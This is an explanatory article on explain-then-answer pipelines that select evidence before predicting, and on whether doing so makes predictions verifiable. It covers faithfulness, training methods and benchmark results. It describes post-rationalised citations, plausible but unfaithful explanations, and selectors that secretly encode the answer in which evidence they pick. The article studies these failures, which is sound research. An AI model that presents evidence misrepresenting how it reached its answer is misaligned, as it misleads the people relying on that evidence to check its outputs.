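# Explain-then-answer pipelines: selecting evidence before answering, and whether it makes predictions easier to verify

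## What an explain-then-answer pipeline is and what verifying it means

An explain-then-answer pipeline is a machine-learning system that produces its evidence before its answer. In the first stage, a selector picks out part of the input, such as a few words, a sentence or a region of an image, or writes a short explanation. In the second stage, an answerer produces an answer from that evidence. The stages may be two separate models or a single language model instructed to quote first and then answer.

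Researchers build these systems mostly so that people can check them. Reading one sentence and judging whether an answer follows from it is much less work than reading the whole document. The idea of training a system to select its evidence goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola wanted evidence short enough to read and complete enough to stand in for the full text. "Checking" can mean two different things, and how far people can check such a system depends on which one is meant.

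### A trial report in five sentences

Medicine offers a natural example. More than 100 reports of randomised trials appear every day, according to *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), and the organisations that synthesise them by hand struggle to keep up. That paper set models a task: given a treatment, a comparator and an outcome, infer the reported effect and extract the text that supports it. The dataset had over 10,000 such prompts, and *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020) added another 2,503. Those reports are long articles. An invented one of five sentences is enough to show the mechanism:

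1. Doctors randomly assigned 400 patients with severe pneumonia to the drug or to a placebo, 200 to each.
2. Patients on the drug left intensive care two days sooner than patients on placebo.
3. By day 30, 31 patients on the drug had died, against 48 on placebo, a statistically significant difference.
4. Side effects were equally common in the two groups.
5. After one year, the number of deaths no longer differed significantly between the groups.

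The question is whether the drug reduced deaths. The selector returns sentence 3, and the answerer reads it and answers "yes".

### Three orders of work

Let x be the input (the report), e the evidence and y the answer, and let p(e | x) be the probability that the selector produces evidence e from input x. A pipeline can combine these pieces in three ways.

Hard bottleneck: p(e | x) p(y | e)

Soft staging: p(e | x) p(y | x, e)

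Answer first: p(y | x) p(e | x, y)

With a hard bottleneck, the answerer receives only sentence 3 of the report. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write this as m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x). The selector m_s outputs a one or a zero for each word, and multiplying this output with the text blanks out every word marked zero. The answerer m_p works on what remains. With soft staging, the selector still goes first, but the answerer has access to the whole report, as when someone prompts a chatbot to quote its evidence and then answer. An answer-first system answers from the full report and looks for evidence afterwards.

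Soft staging and answer first are mathematically similar. The chain rule of probability can factor any joint distribution over evidence and answers in either order, so neither formula rules out any joint distribution. For example, a soft-staged system can quote sentence 3 and take its answer from sentence 2. The hard bottleneck does restrict the distribution, because once the evidence is fixed, the answer cannot vary with the rest of the report.

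Even with this bottleneck, the system may decide on its answer before it selects the evidence. The selector reads the full text, so it may compute an answer internally and then pick a sentence that leads the answerer to the same one. Jacovi and Goldberg call this chain "predict-select-predict", with the first prediction hidden. They propose making that prediction explicit. In "predict-select-verify", the model answers from the full text, a selector picks evidence, and the model must then give the same answer from the evidence alone.

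In *Making Document-Level Information Extraction Right for the Right Reasons* (2021), Tang, Rajan and colleagues applied that order to brain MRI reports. Their system ranks the sentences of a report by estimated influence on the prediction. It feeds the model the top sentence, then the top two, and so on, until the model repeats its original label with at least 0.8 times the original probability. Passing this test means the chosen sentences are enough for the model to reproduce its label at that level of probability. It doesn't show whether the model relied on only those sentences when it had the whole report. "Verify" here refers to a check by the model, not by a radiologist.

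In question answering, the answerer usually receives the question, q, along with the evidence, so the hard bottleneck becomes p(e | x, q) p(y | e, q). For instance, in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) select evidence only from the document and leave the query visible. The answerer needs the question because, in the example, sentence 3 alone doesn't determine whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

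Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, quantified this by training versions of T5, a Google language model, on multiple-choice commonsense questions with human-written explanations. One model received the explanation and the answer choices, while another also received the question. Adding the question raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% on one version of the dataset and from 68.6% to 80.8% on another. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the gain was only about one percentage point, probably because that dataset's instructions asked for self-contained explanations.

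Hiding the question therefore changes the task and can reduce accuracy. But if the question is shown and names a famous drug, a model may be able to answer it without using sentence 3.

### Kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to check is text copied from the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and call such evidence "highlights". A highlight is sufficient if it implies the answer by itself, and comprehensive if it includes all the evidence for the answer, so that the remaining text no longer implies it. In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and says they won't waste any more words on it. The highlight "extraordinarily horrendous" is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the rest of the review is still clearly negative.

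Sentence 3 of the trial report passes both tests because it implies that the drug reduced deaths, and nothing in the other four sentences does. But selecting only sentence 3 leaves out sentence 5, which any doctor would want to see. Both tests concern only evidence that supports the answer, so a selector can pass them while omitting the evidence against it.

Highlights vary in size from words to paragraphs. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) uses single sentences. Its model tries to solve the task from each sentence separately and learns to give high scores to the sentences that gave the best results.

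Quoted evidence also does not always match the source. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measures the share of a model's quotations that exactly match a continuous stretch of the source. That share is between 0.98 and 1.00 when the software forces exact copying, but falls as low as 0.37 on one specialised dataset when the model quotes freely. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo failed to return any valid quotation for 40% of trial reports, and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 25%, while failures stayed below 5% on three of their other four datasets. Both models are now old. The fault is easy to catch, because a program can search the source for the quoted string.

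In an image, the evidence is a region marked by a box or an outline, which a hard-bottleneck system can crop and pass on. A region is not a statement, so someone has to interpret it. For example, a crop of an X-ray supports the answer "fracture" only for a viewer who can read X-rays.

Free-text explanations are sentences that the selector writes itself. They can supply knowledge that the input lacks. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the case of a dog running on a race track and the claim that it is running around its yard. The explanation for why these conflict is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, and no highlight can state that. (They also list structured explanations, such as chains of facts, which constrain the form of what the annotator writes.)

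The same freedom can mislead the reader. Elbakian and Carton imagine a moderation system that wrongly removes a comment that uses a mild swear word to praise a restaurant's barbecue. The free-text explanation is that the comment contains the word and that the word is a personal attack. Someone who reads only this explanation may well agree with the removal, but they would see the mistake at once if they read the quoted comment.

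### Faithful and plausible

A convincing explanation may have nothing to do with how the model got its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the two standard terms. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

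People cannot tell that an explanation is unfaithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with this system because the highlights look more sensible when the answer is correct, even though they reflect nothing about the model's reasoning. So human approval and better human performance don't show that an explanation is faithful.

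They are equally wary of designers' claims that a system is inherently interpretable, which they think need testing like any other claim. They also doubt that perfect faithfulness exists, and ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. Both warnings apply to the hard bottleneck, which Jain and colleagues describe as faithful "by construction".

### Support and evidence use

For Elbakian and Carton, verifying a prediction over a document means checking what evidence the model is using and whether that evidence supports the answer. Evidence *supports* an answer if, read on its own, it justifies the answer. A system *uses* its evidence if the answer depends causally on it, so that changing the evidence changes the answer. Either can be true without the other. The trial pipeline answers "yes" in every cell of the table below.

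| | The evidence supports the answer | The evidence does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the evidence | The selector returns sentence 3, and the answerer takes "yes" from the death counts. Swap the two counts and the answer becomes "no". | The selector returns sentence 2, and the answerer infers fewer deaths from the shorter stay in intensive care. Make the stay longer and the answer becomes "no". |
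| The answer does not depend on the evidence | The system shows sentence 3, but "yes" comes from what the model learned about the drug in training. Swap the counts and it still answers "yes". | The system shows sentence 4, on side effects, and "yes" comes from training. No edit to sentence 4 makes a difference. |

The mistake at the top right is realistic. *Jointly Extracting Interventions, Outcomes, and Findings from RCT Reports with LLMs* (2023) includes a brain surgery trial in which patients in the treatment group spent 3 days in intensive care instead of 6, but 30-day mortality was not significantly lower. An answerer that guessed survival from length of stay would get this trial wrong. A reader who saw the evidence would notice that it concerns a different outcome.

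The two cells on the left are harder to tell apart because the reader sees the same thing in both. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls the bottom-left case post-rationalisation, where the model settles on an answer first and attaches a fitting source afterwards. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model along with the question.) Under that paper's definition, a citation is faithful only if the source both supports the answer and causally influenced it. Under the definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, the top-right case is also faithful, because the bad evidence did produce the answer. Much confusion about "faithfulness" comes from this difference, and having separate names for support and evidence use avoids it.

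The methods for checking them differ too. A person, or a second model trained to judge whether one text implies another, can assess support from the evidence and the answer alone. This shows whether the source could support the claim, not whether it caused it, as van Dort and Heuss (2026) point out in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. Testing for causes requires editing the sentence, removing it, or altering the model's internal activity. Van Dort and Heuss altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They found that whether the model added a citation depended heavily on matching names between question and document, and that its internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. A correct answer with a correct citation can therefore come from two parallel processes.

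Soft staging adds another complication, since the answer may depend on other text as well as the evidence shown. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) remove retrieved documents one at a time and label each by whether the system cited it and whether removing it changed the output. In their worked example, the citations match the benchmark's supporting documents, but one cited document has only weak influence, while seven uncited ones change the output. The count of seven calls for some caution because the cut-off for "influential" is normally the median influence score within each example, so about half the documents qualify almost automatically. Even so, the example shows that the documents a system cites can differ from those that shaped its answer.

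Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, define verification as determining whether an answer is correct. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to verification, and think that if the evidence supports the answer, it mostly doesn't matter whether the model used it. For a factual question, a passage from a trusted source can be enough by itself. But they limit the argument to a person making a decision with an AI's advice, and set aside debugging and auditing. Within that limit they seem right. A doctor who wants to know about one drug can read sentence 3 without caring how the system reached "yes". A hospital that plans to run the system over thousands of new reports, though, needs to know whether it uses the evidence, because a system that answers from memory will do well on familiar drugs but keep giving the familiar answer when a new trial contradicts it.

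Support is not always easy to establish either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians judged only 60.6% of a medical assistant's individual citations supportive. Evidence also can't always be understood when read on its own. In *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), annotators chose a single sentence that entails the answer to a question. One such sentence is "Its official capacity is 107,601", and readers need the surrounding passage to learn that "it" is Michigan Stadium. Sentence 3 of the trial report has a milder version of this problem, because it doesn't name the drug. When the passage in *QED* contained a correct short answer, 77% of cases allowed a one-sentence explanation of this kind; the others often needed several sentences.

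### What a hard bottleneck guarantees

A hard bottleneck guarantees only that the unselected text cannot reach the answerer directly. If the selector returns only sentence 3, the answerer cannot read sentence 2 and draw a conclusion from the length of stay. No prompt or training penalty can guarantee this for a system that receives the whole report. Jain and colleagues claim this guarantee for their own system but concede that it doesn't explain why the selector chose that evidence or how the answerer uses it.

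That leaves three gaps. First, the choice of sentence can itself signal the answer (leakage), for instance if the selector returns an early sentence for "yes" and a late one for "no". Second, the answerer can answer from memory, because the bottleneck blocks the rest of the report but not what the answerer learned in training. Third, the selector can omit contrary evidence. The answerer never sees sentence 5, and a doctor who trusts the pipeline enough to read only sentence 3 will not learn that the difference in deaths had disappeared after a year.

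## How an evidence selector is trained

Most datasets record answers but not evidence. A beer review comes with a star rating, for example, but nobody has marked the words that explain it. Researchers who train a selector on such data have to judge its choices by how well an answerer predicts the answer from the selected words.

### Learning from answers alone

Lei and colleagues worked with 1.5 million beer reviews, whose authors had rated appearance, smell and other aspects from 0 to 5 stars. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and trained two networks together. The selector gives each word a probability of being kept, and a random draw turns those probabilities into a string of ones and zeros. The answerer receives only the words marked one and predicts the rating. Training tries to lower a cost with three parts:

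cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (breaks)

A break is any point where a selected word is next to an unselected one, so the last term favours phrases over scattered words. The researchers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ beforehand.

Take an invented review, "It pours a lovely deep amber but smells rather stale", whose author gave the beer's appearance 4.5 stars, or 0.9. Let λ₁ be 0.01 and λ₂ be 0.02. One candidate selection is the phrase "lovely deep amber", with three words and two breaks. If the answerer predicts 0.8 from it, the cost is

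0.01 + 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.08

Another candidate keeps "lovely" and "amber" but drops "deep". It is one word shorter but has four breaks. If the answerer again predicts 0.8, the cost is

0.01 + 2 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.11

The phrase wins, and training should make the selector more likely to choose it.

This outcome depends on the weights. Keeping all ten words gives a loss of 0.10, even if the answerer predicts the rating perfectly. Keeping none gives a loss of 0.09 if the answerer falls back on an average rating of 0.6. If both weights double, the empty selection has the lowest loss of the four, and if they shrink to a quarter, the whole review does. When Jain and colleagues trained selectors this way, they had to run 20 searches over the weights to get good results, and in many cases the selector still kept the whole document or nothing.

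The training objective also takes very little account of the reader. It favors any short, unbroken selection that helps the answerer, whether or not a person would see why it helps. This includes selections that act as a private signal between the two networks.

Still, the method mostly selected words from relevant sentences. Lei and colleagues tested it on 994 beer reviews in which annotators had marked what each sentence was about. Of the words selected for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, compared with 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Selecting the words with the highest attention weights, which a network assigns to words as it reads, gave 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. The test is lenient because any word from the right sentence counts, even one that doesn't indicate whether the beer looked good or bad.

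### Getting a gradient through a selection

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. This works for the answerer but not for the selector. Suppose the selector gives "deep" a probability of 0.5. Raising this to 0.501 almost never changes the outcome of the random draw, so the loss stays the same and its derivative is zero. When the outcome does change, the loss jumps and has no derivative.

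The *average* cost over all possible draws does change smoothly with the probabilities. But ten words already allow 1,024 selections, and a typical review of 145 words allows more than 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient from a few random selections, using a technique called REINFORCE. It rests on an identity, in which z is the selection and x the review:

gradient of the average cost = average of [cost × gradient of log p(z | x)]

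Computing the right-hand side requires the loss of each sampled selection, but not the derivative of that loss. Each update makes the sampled selection less likely in proportion to its loss, so over many updates low-loss selections become more likely relative to high-loss ones.

The gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose the selector always keeps "lovely" and "amber", and keeps "deep" with probability p. The average loss is then 0.08p + 0.11(1 − p), which falls by 0.03 for each unit increase in p, so training should raise p. At p = 0.5, a draw that includes "deep" gives a gradient estimate of 0.08/0.5 = 0.16, and a draw without it gives −0.11/0.5 = −0.22. These average to the correct −0.03, but each is several times too large, and the first has the wrong sign. A real selector makes such a draw for every word in the review at once.

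Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the coin flip with a draw that gradients can pass through. For each word the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, and the draw has four steps:

1. Pick a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the range slightly, for example with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
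4. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

When a and b are both 0.5, u = 0.1 gives exactly 0, u = 0.5 gives about 0.58, and u = 0.9 gives exactly 1. About 16% of draws give 0 and 21% give 1. All the randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on the selector, so the effect of a small change in a or b can be calculated with ordinary calculus whenever the result falls between 0 and 1.

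The answerer receives each word's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) multiplied by the result. A zero removes the word, while 0.58 passes on a weakened copy, so the hard bottleneck applies only to words with an exact zero. Every other word counts as selected.

A simple formula gives the probability of an exact zero, so the expected amount of selected text can be calculated without sampling. Bastings and colleagues used this to target a chosen share of the text. During training, the penalty weight rises when the selector keeps too much text and falls when it keeps too little, so it doesn't have to be guessed. On the beer reviews, the share of selected words that came from the right sentences was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. Their own version of the REINFORCE method reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% with the same amount of selected text.

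They also tested five-way sentiment classification of sentences from film reviews. Using about 40% of the text, the new method scored 45.8% and REINFORCE scored 42.2%. A model with the full text scored 47.4%.

### Setting how much to select

Choosing a target share and reaching it are different things, and penalties on length tend to overshoot. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, started from a principle in information theory: a good summary keeps as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the answer. Nobody can calculate those quantities exactly for real text, so they minimised a related expression:

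prediction loss + β × Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

Here pⱼ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence j, π is the target share, and β sets the weight of the second term. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The trial report from the previous section has five sentences, so a target of one sentence means π = 0.2. If the selector gives every sentence a probability of 0.2, the sum of the KL terms is zero, but the selector is choosing at random. The sum rises to 2.50 if it is certain to keep sentence 3 and drop the other four, 8.05 if it is certain to keep all five, and 1.12 if it is certain to drop all five. A plain length penalty is always lower when fewer sentences are kept, whereas the KL sum rises as any sentence's probability moves away from 0.2 in either direction. The selector therefore becomes certain about a sentence only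 where that improves the prediction enough to outweigh the increase in the penalty.

Paranjape and colleagues also found REINFORCE unstable and used a different smooth substitute for the coin flip, Gumbel-Softmax. After training, the system ranks the sentences by probability and keeps the top fraction π.

The new objective selected close to the target share of sentences, while a length penalty designed to stop at the target selected far fewer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the target was 20%. The new objective selected 22% on average, and the length penalty selected 4%. On MultiRC, where models judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true, the target was 25%. The new objective selected 26%, and the length penalty selected 11%.

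Accuracy improved less, with the model scoring 62.1 on MultiRC under the new objective and 61.7 under the length penalty. A model with the full passage scored 66.8. An answerer that received human-marked evidence in both training and testing scored 76.6, almost ten points more than with the full passage. People mark evidence to justify a label they already know, so a selector may never match them. But the result suggests that most of the lost accuracy comes from poor selection, since the same kind of answerer does well with a few good sentences.

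### Training the stages separately

Joint training is difficult because each network has to learn from the other's mistakes. Early on, the answerer learns from nearly random selections, and the selector gets its feedback from an answerer that has learned very little. Jain and colleagues avoided this with a method called FRESH, which trains the parts one after another:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full text, and use it to score how important each word is. The scores can come from attention weights or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word.
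2. Turn the scores into evidence by keeping either the k highest-scoring words or the stretch of k words with the highest total. These selections can also serve as labels for training a separate extractor.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever receives the extracts.

Training doesn't require passing a gradient through the selection, and it has no penalty weights to tune. The separate extractor is optional, since training one didn't improve the results.

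The importance scores do not need to be faithful to what the first classifier relied on, because the final classifier sees only the extract either way. However, the first classifier learns to predict the answer from the whole text, and its importance scores determine which parts the final classifier sees. FRESH therefore explicitly follows the sequence that Jacovi and Goldberg call "predict-select-predict", which a jointly trained selector follows implicitly.

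Jain and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks, using models built on BERT (a text encoder Google released in 2018) or a close relative. The scores below are macro F1, which balances precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. Brackets give the lowest and highest scores across repeated runs with different random starting points (seeds). "Jointly trained" is the method of Lei and colleagues.

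| Task | Text kept | Full text | Jointly trained | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 20% | .90 (.89–.90) | .74 (.47–.84) | .81 (.80–.82) |
| Topic of news articles | 20% | .94 (.94–.94) | .92 (.90–.92) | .91 (.90–.91) |
| Treatment effects in trial abstracts | 10% | .73 (.73–.78) | .53 (.45–.56) | .68 (.59–.73) |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews | 30% | .95 (.93–.97) | .87 (.80–.91) | .94 (.93–.95) |
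| MultiRC | 20% | .68 (.68–.69) | .64 (.61–.65) | .67 (.66–.67) |

FRESH came close to the full-text model on four of the five tasks. The exception was the task that uses single sentences, which average 17 words, so keeping 20% leaves only about three. FRESH's scores were also much steadier across random seeds on most tasks. On the single sentences, the jointly trained model ranged from .47 to .84 depending on the seed. The method of Bastings and colleagues, which Jain and colleagues also tried, ranged from .18 to .78 on news topics.

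The comparison is probably slightly biased toward FRESH, because the table shows the best variant of each method, and FRESH had four variants while the jointly trained model had two. Jain and colleagues also rebuilt the older methods on BERT, which later work found to be a poor selector in joint training, and cut those methods' selections to a fixed length at test time.

The choice of importance score also matters. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) ran FRESH with several scores and found that extracts selected with two of them, DeepLift and scaled attention, did about as well as the full text. On Yelp reviews, the DeepLift extracts scored slightly higher than the full text, at 97.1 against 96.9.

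An answerer can score well on extracts that don't support the answer for a human reader. Jain and colleagues tested this by having people do the answerer's job on 100 documents per task. Given unbroken extracts from film reviews, people identified the sentiment correctly 92% of the time with FRESH, 84% with randomly chosen stretches, and 99% with human-marked evidence. On MultiRC the figures were 69%, 65% and 87%. FRESH guarantees that the answerer used nothing outside the extract, but on MultiRC its extracts were hardly more useful to people than random text.

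### Training on human-marked evidence

One remedy is to train the selector on evidence that people have marked. Paranjape and colleagues did this for a quarter of their training examples, replacing the KL term with a penalty for giving marked sentences a low probability. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, the prediction score rose from 84.7 to 88.8, close to the full-text model's 89.5. On MultiRC it rose from 62.1 to 66.4. Overlap with the human-marked evidence, measured from 0 to 100, improved more, from 45.5 to 66.6 on FEVER and from 24.3 to 54.4 on MultiRC. Labelling evidence in more than a quarter of the examples brought diminishing returns.

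Results were different on clinical trial reports, where the partly labelled model scored only 46.7. A pipeline that trained its selector and answerer separately, with human evidence labels throughout, scored 70.8. Paranjape and colleagues attributed their weak result partly to a keyword search that first cut each report to one passage. Only 51.8% of those passages contained the marked evidence, so the selector often had no chance to pick it. The stronger pipeline also used an encoder pretrained on scientific text.

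*Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again* (Zhang, Rudra and Anand, 2021) combines evidence labels with a hard bottleneck. The first stage of its system, ExPred, is trained to mark the evidence and predict the answer at the same time, with a weighting between the two losses. A separate network then learns to answer from the extracts alone.

Multi-task learning trains one network on several related tasks. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022) treats it as a different approach from explain-then-answer, because a multi-task model can answer without using the explanation it produces. ExPred uses multi-task learning only to improve the selector, and a network that depends on the extract produces the final answer. Zhang and colleagues tested ExPred on fact verification, sentiment and question answering, and report that it substantially outperformed existing approaches.

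The answer labels are still useful in that first stage. A selector trained only on human marks learns which words people choose, and training it to predict the answer as well helps it learn what distinguishes one answer from another. But as in FRESH, the network that selects the evidence has also learned to predict the answer from the full text.

Evidence labels don't always raise accuracy. When Jain and colleagues added them to FRESH, the score rose slightly on trial abstracts and did not rise on MultiRC. Paranjape and colleagues had gained four points on MultiRC, but they selected whole sentences, whereas FRESH selected words, which may explain part of the difference.

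In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) examined why the gains are so uneven. They found that training a model to match human evidence as closely as possible does not necessarily give the best accuracy, and that some human-marked evidence doesn't contain enough information for a model to predict the answer. Loss functions that accounted for this raised accuracy on MultiRC by 3%.

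For verification, the quality of the evidence may matter more than a few points of accuracy. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked crowd workers to compare explanations from two models, one of which had learned from human-marked evidence. The workers judged that this model's explanations better supported its decisions, but they did not assess whether the model had used the evidence to make them.

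### Selectors built on pretrained language models

The original selectors were small recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. Using pretrained models such as BERT instead can lead to worse selections, even though they process language much better. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the basic two-network method on beer aroma data and compared its selections with human-marked words. The F1 score was 44.9 with a three-layer recurrent network, 41.8 with a one-layer version, and 32.0 with BERT. Three more recent training methods also did worse with BERT.

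Yuan and colleagues attribute this to BERT mixing the words together too thoroughly. Each of its 12 layers adds information from the rest of the text to every word's vector. They found that the vectors within a text differed much less at the final output than in other layers. Two other pretrained models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, showed the same pattern. A selector that works from the final layer has to separate "amber" from "but" when their vectors are nearly the same.

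A strong answerer then hides the problem from anyone who monitors only accuracy. Yuan and colleagues counted the test reviews in which the answer was correct even though the selection contained at most 20% of the human-marked words and was at least 30% punctuation, prepositions and similar filler. With BERT, this happened in 47.7% of reviews.

The remedy splits BERT in two. The first seven layers select the evidence, while the words' vectors are still distinct, and the remaining layers predict the answer. The sixth and seventh layers discard words in steps, so that irrelevant words stop influencing the others. During training, the answering layers are also trained on the full text, and an extra loss term penalises them for doing worse with the evidence alone than with the full text. After training, they receive only the evidence.

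With about 10% of the text selected, the F1 score for aroma evidence rose from 32.0 to 64.0. With about 20% selected, it reached 81.9, while the best recurrent method in the comparison scored 72.8. Larger models brought no clear benefit. For appearance, BERT-large scored 88.3 and the standard BERT scored 89.0.

In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2024) instead remove the bottleneck by using a single model to classify the full text and score its words at the same time. To train the scores, they blank out words and check whether the model's prediction stays the same, but they never train the classifier on the blanked-out versions. In their view, this makes the evidence explain the answer rather than determine it.

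On a set of biology abstracts, Brinner and Zarrieß's method scored 0.436 for agreement with human evidence, compared with 0.272 for the two-network method and 0.220 for random scores. However, the answer comes from the whole abstract, so a reader's only reason to believe that the highlighted words produced it is the training procedure. Their classifier also scored 0.710, compared with 0.748 for an ordinary one, although they had expected no loss of accuracy.

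CLARITY, a system introduced in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), adds a step between selecting evidence and answering. It converts the selected stretch of text into a list of concept scores between 0 and 1, then predicts the label from those scores. The concepts are meant to show what information the model took from the text, in addition to which text it used. The number of concepts ranges from 50 for film-review sentiment to 200 for sorting encyclopedia entries. Besides the usual prediction loss, training penalises long or broken-up extracts, too many active concepts, and concepts that duplicate each other.

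When built on BERT, CLARITY averaged 91.1% accuracy over four tasks, compared with 91.2% for ordinary BERT. Larger encoders gave less consistent evidence when Bailleux and colleagues repeated the training. Extracts from DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, had a stability score of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for those from RoBERTa-large. A hospital that retrained the larger system could therefore see the selected evidence change more, even if the answers stayed much the same.

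At the concept stage, a user can set a concept's score to 0 or 1 and see whether the prediction changes, which directly tests whether the answer depends on that concept. But the bottleneck before this stage is weaker than it appears, because the concept stage receives vectors that the encoder computed from the whole text. As Jain and colleagues point out, such a vector may carry information from any other word. Removing the unselected words at that point doesn't remove what they have already contributed to the selected words' vectors. An optional shortcut also passes the encoder's output straight to the final classifier.

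The concepts are also hard to interpret. No training loss ties a concept to a meaning that a person has specified, and the concepts in the restaurant review analysis are numbered, not named. Bailleux and colleagues expected each concept to capture a separate idea, but found that the concepts worked collectively and responded similarly to food, service, noise and ambience. Concept 12 was highly active for all four, and their best guess is that it captures general sentiment.

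## How the choice of evidence can leak the answer

The selector reads the whole input, so it can predict the answer and encode it in its choice of words, even if the answerer receives only those words, unaltered.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. An ordinary classifier reads a whole film review and labels it positive or negative. The selector then returns the first word of the review if the label is positive, and the first two words if it is negative. The answerer learns that one word means "positive" and two words mean "negative". This pipeline can be as accurate as the classifier inside it, and the answerer receives only the selected evidence, but that evidence doesn't explain the answer.

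A reader would notice something wrong with that output. In a second version, the selector returns the three most positive words when the classifier's label is positive and the three most negative words when it is negative. This evidence looks reasonable, but the decision still comes from a classifier that read the whole text. A developer could train a single network to imitate the classifier and selector together, and the resulting pipeline would look ordinary. Joint training can produce the same behavior unintentionally, because it rewards the two networks only for predicting the answer from a small selection of the text.

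### One pixel is enough

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed this happening with L2X, an existing method for training a selector and an answerer together. They used MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. When the selector could pass on only one pixel per image, the pipeline still named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image.

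A selector can reveal which digit an image shows through its choice of a single pixel, even though nobody could read the digit from that pixel alone. It can recognise the digit and then pick a pixel whose position stands for it. A choice among 784 pixels can carry up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits of information, and naming one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The real capacity is a little lower because L2X hides pixels by multiplying them by zero, so if black pixels already have the value zero, selecting one looks the same as selecting nothing. A digit with 100 inked pixels still leaves about 6.6 bits.

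The choice of evidence from a text can also convey more information than the label requires. Choosing one word from a 145-word beer review can convey about 7.2 bits, while a positive or negative label needs only one bit. Choosing one of the five sentences in the trial report can convey 2.3 bits.

Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training favours such codes. In their Lemma 1, they assume that the input fully determines the answer, that there are no more possible answers than features (pixels or words, for example), and that training penalises each additional selected feature. The best-scoring selector then picks at most one feature per input.

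In the proof, each answer has its own reserved feature. The selector determines the answer from the full input and selects the feature reserved for it, and the answerer looks up which answer that feature stands for. Every prediction is correct, so selecting more features could only increase the penalty. When the input leaves the answer uncertain, the selection can also encode probabilities. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of 784 pixels, and the answerer can assign a different set of probabilities to each.

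Their Lemma 2 concerns features that only determine which other features matter. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain, and its inputs include troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. The selector can use the troponin result to choose which image to pass on. The answerer can then infer the result from the kind of image it receives, so including troponin would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. A doctor reading the selected evidence would not see that troponin had affected the prediction.

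The lemma covers any process that branches in this way, as long as each branch uses a different set of features. Jethani and colleagues tested it on artificial data where the sign of one variable decided which of two formulas produced the answer. That variable mattered in every example, but L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the formulas, and a similar method, INVASE, in 38% to 47%.

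*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extended this result to a wider class called switch features, which matter only through the range their value falls in. For example, a café may sell ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the answerer can treat a missing temperature as a sign of warmth.

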